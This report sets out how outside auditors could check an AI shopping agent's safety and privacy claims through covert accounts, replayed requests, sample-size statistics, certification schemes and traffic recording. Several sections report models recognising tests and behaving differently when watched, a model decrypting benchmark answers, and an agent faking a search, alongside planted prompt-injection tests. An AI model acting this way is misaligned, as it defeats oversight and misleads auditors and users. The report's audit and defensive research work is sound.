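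The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, and hoped that cars sold in the United States would prove it. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in a laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Similar cars passed when California's regulator gave them the official test in its own laboratory, according to Fortune (2015).

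The evidence was the difference between the road and laboratory results. High road readings alone might have come from a faulty car or a steep route, and the laboratory readings alone looked fine. But the difference did not establish the cause. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the software until September 2015. A covert test of Porter could likewise show that something changes when a test is unannounced, but finding out why would take someone with the power to demand answers.

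An AI company could deliberately cheat, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, by recognising an auditor's accounts from their internet addresses or payment cards and changing how the agent behaves for them. An agent can also behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it, because the model may detect signs of the test.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent tasks came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its predecessors.

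Standard laboratory tests can be even easier for a model to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports a case in which a model recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

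An agent's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat, then added a sentence telling them it was part of a benchmark. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour when it assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026.

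Agents can also make worse safety decisions in tests than in live use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they studied by comparing decisions in tests with similar decisions in live use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. An agent's wrong guess about a test's purpose may therefore distort the result more than its knowledge that it is being tested.

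An auditor could allow for the error from test awareness with a safety margin if it always ran in one direction, but at present it is hard to know even which way to adjust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, but published little about how those choices changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the test. It is more practical to make the test look like ordinary use.

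### Covert accounts

To test Porter's claim that it asks before every payment, an audit office would first invent some customers. Each needs an inbox with some history, a phone number, a payment card and a plausible set of errands. The office writes shopping tasks, some involving misleading web pages, and gives each customer a few a week. Testers record what appears on the screen and later compare the card statements with the approvals they gave.

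The AI company doesn't have to cooperate, but the office will need a bank willing to issue the cards. The test covers the product as customers get it, including the app, the filters and whichever model the company has routed the account to. This makes it the best check on claims about what users can see Porter do.

Researchers have long used accounts like these, called sock puppets, to study social media and search engines. Most sock puppets follow fixed rules, which makes their behaviour predictable. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run them instead, because agents behave in more varied ways. Using agents would also make thousands of test purchases affordable. But accounts run by the same model may share habits that a company could learn to detect, so people should run some of them.

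Test purchases are real and can harm other people. A small shop loses money if it ships an order and then has to refund it, and a test booking can take the last seat on a flight. The office could avoid most of this harm by opening its own online shops, where the money returns to it, and using other people's shops for only a small share of the runs. Messages should go only to addresses the office controls. The office should also block other visitors from any page that contains planted instructions, because a real customer's agent might otherwise find and follow them.

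### Legal protection for testers

Terms of service often forbid false identities and automated use, so the company could close the tester's accounts or sue. In the United States, two court decisions have made prosecution less likely. In 2020, a federal court held in Sandvig v. Barr that researchers who wanted to create fake accounts on job sites to look for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main federal law on computer misuse by breaking the sites' terms alone. The Supreme Court also read that law narrowly the next year, in Van Buren v. United States. Neither decision protects a tester from a lawsuit for breach of contract or makes it legal to give a bank a false name.

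Brundage and colleagues recommend that lawmakers and AI companies create safe harbours, legal protections for people who test in good faith. Testers would keep the protection only if they followed established practice, and the rules would have to ensure that someone was still liable if a test caused harm. Testers using covert accounts might reasonably be required to spend only their own money, avoid real users' data and promptly report dangerous flaws to the company.

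The law that creates a public audit office could include this protection. A private auditor could get the company to agree in advance to covert tests at any time during the year. The company would then know that tests will happen, but not when or from which accounts. European banks already accept similar tests under a framework called TIBER-EU, in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems and only a small control team inside the bank knows about it. For Porter, such a team could step in if a test went wrong, but it would have to keep the test secret from the engineers who run the agent.

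### Replaying live requests

Covert accounts cover only the situations that testers think of, whereas replay starts from what customers really asked. In the version Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, the company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. A different model then writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as it did for real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method among those the company now uses.

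An auditor could adapt this to Porter by copying live requests to a second instance. When that instance tried to pay for something, a dummy payment service would record the attempt and return a convincing receipt without moving any money. The auditor would then check whether the user had approved the payee and amount.

Replay hides the test from the model but not from the company, which has to supply the stored requests. The auditor should therefore draw the sample with its own random numbers and do its own grading. The company would still know about the audit, but it could not leave out awkward cases without altering its records.

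Privacy is a bigger problem here than with invented customers. Porter's requests contain real emails, including emails from people who never agreed to Porter's terms, and automatic removal of names can miss details that identify someone. An auditor should use only requests from users who have consented, and read them on company premises. This may skew the sample, though, because people who share their data may use Porter differently from those who refuse.

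The second instance must also have no live connections. If it could reach a real shop, it would buy a train ticket that the first instance had already bought. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with coding agents, since an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test was meant to predict. They had another model imitate the tools, and a judge model then compared each imitated run with the real one. At first the judge mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only copies of network services. Shops may be harder to imitate because prices and stock change by the minute.

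Replay also gives imprecise estimates. Most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured in live use, but one was far off. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The measured rate was 35.2. If the limit were 10 in every 100,000, an auditor relying on that forecast would pass a model that should fail. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, which better engineering might fix.

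Outsiders can try replay without the company's records, but it works less well for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share. On average, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within about a factor of three of the real ones. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

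Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started instead from public records of real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway and had a second model continue it, playing both the user and the tools. A judge model compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the original sessions 43% of the time and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 audits, no model stated outright that it was in a test, though five raised the possibility. With a public collection of shopping sessions, shared with the users' permission, an audit office could build similar tests for Porter.

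### Comparing announced and covert tests

The auditor can also run the same kind of test from two sets of accounts, one that the company knows about and one that is covert. Both sets should be used during the same weeks, so that any change to Porter affects both. The tasks should be equally difficult but use different names, products and prices, or the company could recognise the covert tasks from the announced ones.

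Suppose Porter makes 4 unapproved payments in 1,000 announced runs and 16 in 1,000 covert runs. The overall failure rate is 1%, and a standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.016 − 0.004) ÷ √(0.01 × 0.99 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.7

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. Both rates are far above one in 10,000, so Porter fails its payment claim either way. The gap is also a reason to distrust the company's other announced results.

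A difference in rates could still have an innocent explanation. For example, the covert accounts may be newer, and Porter may handle new customers differently. The auditor should match the accounts by age and card type before drawing conclusions. Equal rates would not prove that Porter behaves the same way with real customers, because a model that detects artificial tasks may also detect them when they come from a covert account.

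### How many clean runs are enough

If Porter makes an unapproved payment at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Auditors usually want that chance to be no more than 5% before they rule out a rate. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 runs with no unapproved payments.

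The table shows what different numbers of clean runs establish and how many unapproved payments could still occur daily if each of the 2 million users made one payment a day.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Unapproved payments a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 200 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 20 |

A report that Porter "passed all 5,000 tests" could mislead readers, because Porter's failure rate could still be six times the limit. At $5 a purchase, 29,956 runs would charge about $150,000 to the office's cards, but the office could recover most of that if it owned the shops.

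This test is also hard for an honest company to pass. If Porter's true rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 runs without a failure. After one failure, the auditor could still confirm the claim, but would need about 47,400 runs in total with no second failure. The auditor should decide before starting how many runs to do and how many failures to allow, because otherwise it could be tempted to stop when the results suit it.

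### Repeating the same scenario

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. It is cheaper to write 25 shopping scenarios and run each one 40 times, but runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. If Porter correctly asks before buying a particular pair of shoes, it will probably ask the next time too. Survey researchers correct for this with a formula in which N is the number of runs, m the number per scenario and r the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

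effective sample = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 114 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 8.8). If all 1,000 were clean, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 2.6%, rather than the 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs. Reaching the equivalent of 29,956 independent runs would take about 264,000 runs, spread over about 6,600 scenarios.

This problem was worse in Lim and Neo's realism check, where the 90 audits came from only ten coding sessions and 92% of the variation in scores was between sessions. If we use that share as the correlation, the formula shows that the 90 audits are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo therefore based their margin of error on the ten sessions.

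Repeating scenarios also weakens comparisons. If the 1,000 announced runs and the 1,000 covert runs had each come from 25 unrelated scenarios, the z of 2.7 would shrink to about 0.9, and the gap between 4 and 16 failures could easily be chance. Using matched scenarios in both sets would recover some of the lost precision, because the auditor could then compare Porter's announced and covert results on each task.

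Using too few accounts causes the same problem if the company routes each user to a single model, because 1,000 runs from ten accounts may miss the other models. An auditor with a fixed budget should add scenarios and accounts before repeating tests.

### What covert tests miss

Some faults are too rare for any affordable test to find reliably. Suppose a payment goes through without approval only when the user's phone loses its connection at a particular moment, which happens once in a million payments. The auditor would have a 3% chance of seeing this in 29,956 runs, but if Porter's users each made one payment a day, it would happen to about two of them daily. Random testing could also entirely miss a deliberately hidden fault triggered only by a particular phrase. Examining the code or the logs is a better way to look for both kinds of fault.

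Faults that develop slowly are also hard to find. Porter's memory might record that a user always approves the weekly grocery order, and after six months Porter might stop asking for approval. A six-week audit would miss this. The office could keep some covert accounts active for years, but each would need regular attention, so there would be few of them. Even if 20 accounts went a year without a problem, the fault could affect up to 14% of users.

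Auditors using covert accounts can see very little of what happens to data inside the company, such as whether a deleted file survives in a backup. They can plant invented personal details and detect some leaks if the details turn up elsewhere. Even if the details never turn up, the company may have kept them or used them for training.

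## Checking safety disclosures

Covert tests can show that a published figure is wrong, but they seldom reveal how the company arrived at it. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the company's records. Which records the auditor needs depends on whether the company published a test result, described a safeguard or listed its incidents.

### Re-running published tests

Porter's company claims that its agent resists planted instructions in at least 99% of cases. Suppose the company bases this on 1,900 tests, in which Porter followed the planted instruction 19 times. The auditor asks for every test case and for the transcripts, which record what Porter read and did. The auditor then picks 200 cases at random and runs them again on the version customers use. Porter's behaviour varies from run to run, so individual results may differ. But if the published rate is right, the auditor should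 see about two failures, and seven or more would need explaining.

A matching number is reassuring only if the test was fair, so the auditor also reads the test cases and checks the settings. An agent will resist a crude instruction in capital letters more easily than one that looks like a note from the user's bank. The company may also have used stricter filters than customers get, or switched off the payment tool, in which case Porter could not have obeyed an instruction to send money.

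Exclusions can change the result greatly. Suppose the company ran 2,000 cases and dropped 100 as technical errors. If Porter had followed the hidden instruction in 31 of those before the software crashed, the true count is 50 failures in 2,000, or 2.5%, instead of 19 in 1,900, or 1%. Scoring can also be wrong, because companies often use a second model to grade the transcripts. That model might record a pass when Porter forwarded a private email and then apologised for it. The auditor should grade a sample by hand and concentrate on the passes, because a failure wrongly marked as a pass makes the company's result look better.

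The hardest problem is finding tests that the company ran and never mentioned. Suppose Porter's true failure rate is 1.5%. In a 500-case test, the company has a 24% chance of seeing five failures or fewer, which it could publish as "1% or less". If it runs the test five times and publishes the best result, that chance rises to about 75%. Something similar happened in early 2025, when Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4.

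An auditor can look for unreported test runs by checking computing bills and the testing software's logs, and by interviewing the engineers. A better solution is for the company to file its test plan with the auditor before testing starts. Medical journals began to require similar advance registration of drug trials in 2005, because companies had published favourable trials and withheld others.

### Twelve failures in 500 tests

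The company may have trained Porter on the attacks in its own tests, so the auditor also needs new ones. Suppose the auditor hides 500 new instructions in emails, web pages and files, and Porter acts on 12 of them, or 2.4%. The claimed limit is 1%, which would mean about five failures on average. If the true rate were exactly 1% and the tests were independent, the chance of at least 12 failures would be:

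P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to 11) C(500, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(500−k) ≈ 0.0052

That is about one in 190, and the probability would be smaller if the true rate were below 1%. This 0.5% is the chance of getting such a result if the claim is true, not the chance that the claim is true. The true rate for attacks like these is probably between 1.2% and 4.2%, the 95% confidence interval.

With 500 tests and a 5% risk of error in either direction, the auditor can set three possible conclusions in advance.

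| Failures in 500 | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The evidence supports a rate below 1% |
| 2 to 9 | The test is inconclusive |
| 10 or more | The evidence contradicts the claim |

The inconclusive range is wide, and an honest company could easily fall into it. If Porter's true failure rate were 0.8%, it would fail about four of 500 tests, and the auditor would need many more tests to confirm the claim.

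Twelve failures would also be weaker evidence if the attacks resembled one another. Suppose the auditor wrote 50 attacks and made ten versions of each, and the results for versions of the same attack had a correlation of 0.2. The 500 tests would then be equivalent to about 179 independent tests with about four failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, four or more failures would occur in 179 independent tests about 11% of the time. The auditor should therefore write more attacks before reporting that the claim is false.

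If the attacks were different enough, the auditor can report that Porter exceeded the 1% limit on these attacks, in the version tested and at default settings. This does not establish that the company lied, because Porter may have failed only 1% of the company's older tests. Re-running those tests would show whether it did. Attacks by criminals may succeed more or less than 2.4% of the time, since criminals may choose better or worse attacks.

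The 12 transcripts may be more useful to the company than the percentage. If nine of the attacks arrived in PDF attachments, its engineers would know to examine how the agent handles them. The auditor would need new attacks for the retest, because the engineers could otherwise block those nine files without fixing the weakness.

### Whether a safeguard works every day

A safeguard can fail because it is poorly designed or because it does not operate as designed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents, made this distinction in July 2026 in advice to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends evidence of both how a company designed its safeguards and whether they worked in the live product.

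To check the design of Porter's approval step, the auditor follows one payment from the user's request to the bank and looks for ways to bypass the step. Subscriptions, saved-card payments and bank transfers should all go through it. The auditor also asks which employees can switch the step off and what happens to a payment if the approval software crashes.

To check how the approval step operated, the auditor needs records for the whole period. If Porter makes one payment a month for each of its 2 million users, it makes 12 million payments between January and June 2027. The auditor should get the list of payments from the firm that processes them, because the test would otherwise miss any payment absent from Porter's own records. A computer can then check whether each payment has an earlier approval for the same payee and amount.

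Suppose 3,000 payments have no match, nearly all from one afternoon in March when the approval software crashed and Porter kept paying without it. That is one payment in 4,000, well above the limit of one in 10,000. The design was at fault, because Porter should have stopped paying when it could not confirm approval. But test purchases on any of the other 180 days would probably have found nothing wrong. A sound design can also fail in use, for example if an engineer switches the approval step off for a week to clear a backlog.

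A step can also work as described but protect almost nobody. If most users press "approve" within a second, they are probably not reading the amount. Porter's company promised only that the agent would ask, so its claim would still be true, but the auditor should mention the problem.

### Finding incidents the company left out

Suppose Porter's company has published 18 serious incidents. An auditor who investigates all 18 can confirm that they happened and were described fairly, but won't learn whether the company left out a nineteenth. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with debts that a company leaves out of its accounts. To find these debts, they start from evidence outside the accounts, such as suppliers' invoices, and check whether it matches the books.

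For Porter, the auditor would start with a random sample of customer complaints, refunds, support tickets and disputed card payments. The auditor would find the cause of each one and check whether that cause is on the published list. The claim being tested requires the company to publish any fault that wrongly spent over $10,000 or exposed the private data of at least 100 users. A single case will rarely reach either threshold, so the auditor has to group cases by cause. For example, if the same fault led to eighty refunds of $150, it cost users $12,000 and belongs on the list.

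The company also promised to publish each fault within 15 days of any employee learning of it. Suppose a support worker recorded a fault on 3 May, engineers opened a file on it on 20 May, and the company published it on 1 June. The company might count 12 days from when the engineers opened the file, but the correct count is 29 days, from when the support worker recorded the fault.

Staff can describe incidents that never produced a ticket. The auditor should interview support workers and engineers as well as managers, include people who have left, and offer a confidential way to report. Comparing the two sources also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed, using a method that biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose the tickets reveal 20 serious faults and the interviews reveal 15, with 10 appearing in both. The estimated total is:

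20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The auditor has found 25 different faults, so about five more probably remain undiscovered. The company's list of 18 is therefore missing at least seven and perhaps 12. The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, but engineers tend to remember the faults that anger many customers. This increases the overlap between the sources and makes the estimate too low.

AIUC recommends that companies record how each incident was discovered and how long that took. This would help an auditor, because if customers notice most of Porter's faults before its own monitoring detects them, other faults have probably gone unnoticed. AIUC also wants companies to record near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but didn't, for example because a safeguard worked. Porter's claim does not cover near misses, but a company that records none in a year may not be looking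 for them.

### A certificate for agents

AIUC-1, a certificate that AIUC launched in 2025, already applies some of these checks to agents that businesses use. It has 51 requirements, according to *What is AIUC-1?*, a guide by ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. The requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. The detailed controls depend on what the agent can do, so an agent that cannot spend money does not need payment limits.

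*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps to fill them. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks, including planted instructions and attempts to make it misuse its tools. Finally, an outside firm audits the evidence against the standard. Sigman works for one such firm, Schellman, which became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. BSI offers the same kind of audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Sensiba says the auditor has to examine the live product's code, settings and logs, not just read policies.

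AIUC reads the auditor's report and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Quarterly tests are better than a yearly audit for a product that changes every week, though an agent could still go through a dozen updates between tests.

The number of simulated attacks varies more than publicity for the certificate suggests. Schellman (2026) refers to thousands of scenarios, and some accounts put the figure above 5,000. But BriefGlance's *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification* reports just over 2,000 evaluations for the automation company UiPath. KPMG's certified agent went through a little more than 900, according to CFO Dive, and KPMG said these found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The 900 tests covered several risks, including invented facts, unsafe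 content and planted instructions. If a quarter of them concerned planted instructions, even passing all of those would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%.

A certificate also may not cover the promise a customer cares about. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, has transaction limits and leaves records of its actions. Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional, supplemental control. So Porter could hold an AIUC-1 certificate and still buy things without asking. A customer would have to read the report behind the certificate to find out whether it asks first.

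### The accountants' version and the trouble with SOC 2

On 19 October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering with AIUC. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the usual audit of a service company's controls. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, says the offering is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

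SOC 2 audits come in two types that match the two checks on Porter's approval step. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how those controls operated over a period, often six or 12 months. An accounting firm gives the opinion, but the company describes its own system and chooses most of the controls. Customers usually see the report only under a confidentiality agreement.

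The value of a SOC 2 report depends on how carefully the accountant works, and doubts about this grew in 2026. Some audit firms and software sellers promise a quick and easy report, which may consist largely of standard text that would fit any company, describing the same tests in the same words and reporting no problems. A customer who reads only one report cannot tell that hundreds of others are nearly identical. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, because firms compete for repeat business.

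In response, the AICPA's Peer Review Board has told the accountants who inspect one another's work how to identify risks in SOC 2 audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for judging controls, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and for describing the system under audit (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). More specific descriptions would make copied reports easier to recognise, but an accountant could still do a poor job of testing a well-described system.

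To look for template reports more directly, an audit office could collect every report from one audit firm, compare the wording, and then ask for the working papers behind a few of the tests. A firm that found no problems at any of 100 clients would be an obvious place to start. The simulated attacks in AIUC-1 also offer some protection, since their results have to come from the agent itself.

### Conflicts of interest in AIUC-1

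The table shows who does each job under AIUC-1.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies that include certificate holders |
| Choosing the agent | The company that sells it |
| Finding gaps and helping to fill them | AIUC |
| Simulated attacks | AIUC |
| Auditing the controls | A firm that the company chooses |
| Accrediting the audit firms | AIUC |
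| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling the insurance | AIUC |

Zeltser thinks this concentration of roles is the scheme's most important weakness, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares it to the position of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also objects that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the seller decides what counts as one and which one to submit. The seller also chooses the auditor, which creates the incentive for leniency that Duflo and colleagues measured in Gujarat.

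AIUC's help with filling gaps deserves more criticism than it has received. According to Sigman, AIUC can help with technical implementation and then test the result. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, has objected that the White House accord does not address this kind of conflict, yet her firm audits under a scheme where a similar conflict can arise.

Audit firms can also have several relationships with AIUC. KPMG holds a certificate for its own agent, is joining the group that helps shape the standard, and may do further assurance work with AIUC. This doesn't prove that KPMG's agent had an easy test, but an outsider would struggle to rule that out.

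AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This is a good answer to the comparison with rating agencies, which did not have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. The incentive is stronger for mistaken refunds, which customers notice and claim for, than for untraced data leaks. It also depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, since insurers often pass part of their risk to others.

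In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC declares a commercial interest in outside assurance and says it therefore does not recommend any particular certificate. It accepts that certificates should inform a buyer's judgement without replacing it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could produce "correlated false confidence", a risk that would apply to AIUC-1 if most sellers adopted it. AIUC proposes a definition of an AI agent in the same document, which partly answers Zeltser, but a definition would not stop a company from submitting only its safest product.

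AIUC's conflict of interest remains even if it is declared, but others could take over most of AIUC's roles. The AICPA might eventually accredit the auditors, since it already sets the rules for SOC 2. An audit office could choose which agent AIUC examines and have a second team repeat a random sample of the simulated attacks, as in the Gujarat trial.

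## Checking privacy disclosures

Two of Porter's five claims concern privacy. Its company promises not to train models on users' email and to delete data within 30 days of a request. Nothing on the user's screen would change if the company broke either promise, so an auditor has to trace what happens to the data.

### One email's path through Porter

Suppose a clinic emails one of Porter's users to confirm a blood test, and she asks Porter to add it to her calendar and book a taxi. Porter opens several emails before it finds the right one. It sends the text to its model, which may run on another company's computers. It saves a note that she has a blood test in March and gives the clinic's address to a taxi firm. If a filter flags the conversation, a contractor may read it. The company might later copy the conversation into a training set. If the user then asks the company to delete her data,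 it has to find all these copies.

| Step | Usual disclosure | Evidence that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The agent reads only what the task needs | A mail server run by the auditor, which records each email the agent opens |
| Transfer to the model provider | Service providers process data on the company's behalf | Contracts, and records of what the company's servers send out |
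| Memory | Users can see and delete what the agent remembers | The stored notes, compared with the list that users see |
| Tool calls | Other companies receive only what they need | Messages that reach a test shop or taxi firm run by the auditor |
| Human review | Staff may read some conversations | Reviewers' access logs and samples of what they saw |
| Training | The company does not train on email | Records of where training data came from, and searches of that data |
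| Deletion | Data is gone within 30 days | Searches of live systems, backups and suppliers after test requests |

Disclosures often stop where data passes to another company. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's privacy policy, which excluded cases where Anthropic only processed data for someone else, such as the maker of an app that runs on Claude. If Porter ran on Claude, the auditor would need the contract between the two companies as well as both policies.

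Private data can also leak through the software that connects an agent to its tools. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Developers add detailed logs, error reports and temporary caches to these servers, which can expose private data even if the source code contains no instruction to send it anywhere.

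### Recording network traffic

An outside auditor can record what an app or browser sends by routing its traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the device and the internet. Encryption normally hides the content, so the auditor also installs a certificate on the test device to let the proxy decrypt it.

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used this method on ten popular AI assistants that run as extensions in the Chrome browser. They had each assistant summarise a page on each of 20 websites and answer a question about it. Half of the sites were private, such as an email account and a university health portal. One assistant, Merlin, captured a Social Security number typed into a tax form and passed users' questions to Google Analytics. Another, Harpa, sent health records, student records and private messages to its own servers, although its listing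 in Chrome's web store included the statement "we do not collect or sell userdata".

Harpa could reply that it processed these pages without keeping them, since recorded traffic proves that data reached a server but not what happened to it there. Vekaria and colleagues also call the collection of health records a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This claim is doubtful, and weaker than the finding that Harpa contradicted its own statement, because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and may not cover an extension that a patient installs.

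The same study tested whether assistants built profiles of their users. The researchers invented a rich young man from southern California who liked horse riding, revealed these facts one at a time, and then asked yes-or-no questions about him. When the facts came up in searches, four of the ten assistants answered correctly about all five. But two of the four, Sider and Monica, had also answered "yes" to the questions about age and interests in a control test that revealed none of the facts. An auditor should include questions whose correct answer is "no", because an assistant that tends to agree would otherwise appear to remember facts about the user.

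Chatbot websites also carry trackers, which are other companies' programs for measuring use or targeting adverts. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Many chatbots put a short summary of the conversation in the page title, which trackers collect by default. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but on a legal chatbot it might reveal an immigration problem. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked titles or prompts, and for eight of those 13, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address.

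The result also depends on what the tester does during the session. Bekos and colleagues examined nine of the leaking chatbots more closely. Six sent the title or prompt to a tracker as soon as the user submitted a question, but all nine did so when the user returned to an earlier conversation. A tester who asked one question and stopped would have missed the leaks in the other three.

These results cover website visits made from the eastern United States over two weeks, with tracking cookies accepted. The operators of ChatGPT and Grok removed these trackers during the study, and the operator of a legal chatbot fixed its settings after the researchers got in touch.

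Traffic recording is less useful for an agent like Porter, which does most of its work on the company's servers. The auditor can record the request that the user's phone sends to Porter, but cannot see where the servers send it next. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) describe a mild version of this problem in *Tracking Conversations*. Microsoft's Copilot used its own web address to send data to Clarity, a Microsoft service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. A check that looked only for unfamiliar addresses would have missed this transfer.

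### Comparing policies with practice

The auditor checks a privacy policy against recorded traffic by breaking the policy into separate statements of who receives which data and why, then looking for transfers that no statement covers. Software can help with long policies. *LADFA* (2026) describes several such tools, including PoliGraph, which maps the data flows in a policy and found more inconsistencies with actual practice than an earlier tool, PoliCheck.

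Jazlan and colleagues made this comparison by hand for 20 chatbots, using the prompt "pregnancy test near me". They found that 17 shared some information with outside companies, and three sent readable conversation text to Clarity. All 20 policies mentioned purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight did not name the recipients that the researchers saw. The policies of the three chatbots that sent text to Clarity named other recipients but not Clarity. A partial list like this can mislead readers more than a vague policy, because they may assume the list is complete.

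Bekos and colleagues found that several companies denied selling or sharing data for targeted advertising while advertising trackers on their sites collected conversation titles. They suspect the companies had not fully considered what the trackers collect. If so, managers asked whether the policy was true would have given an honest but wrong answer.

Sometimes it is hard to establish what a company has promised. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including six for OpenAI alone. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, though for Amazon they relied on a notice in the chatbot because its privacy policy did not mention AI training. The companies usually excluded business customers' data from training.

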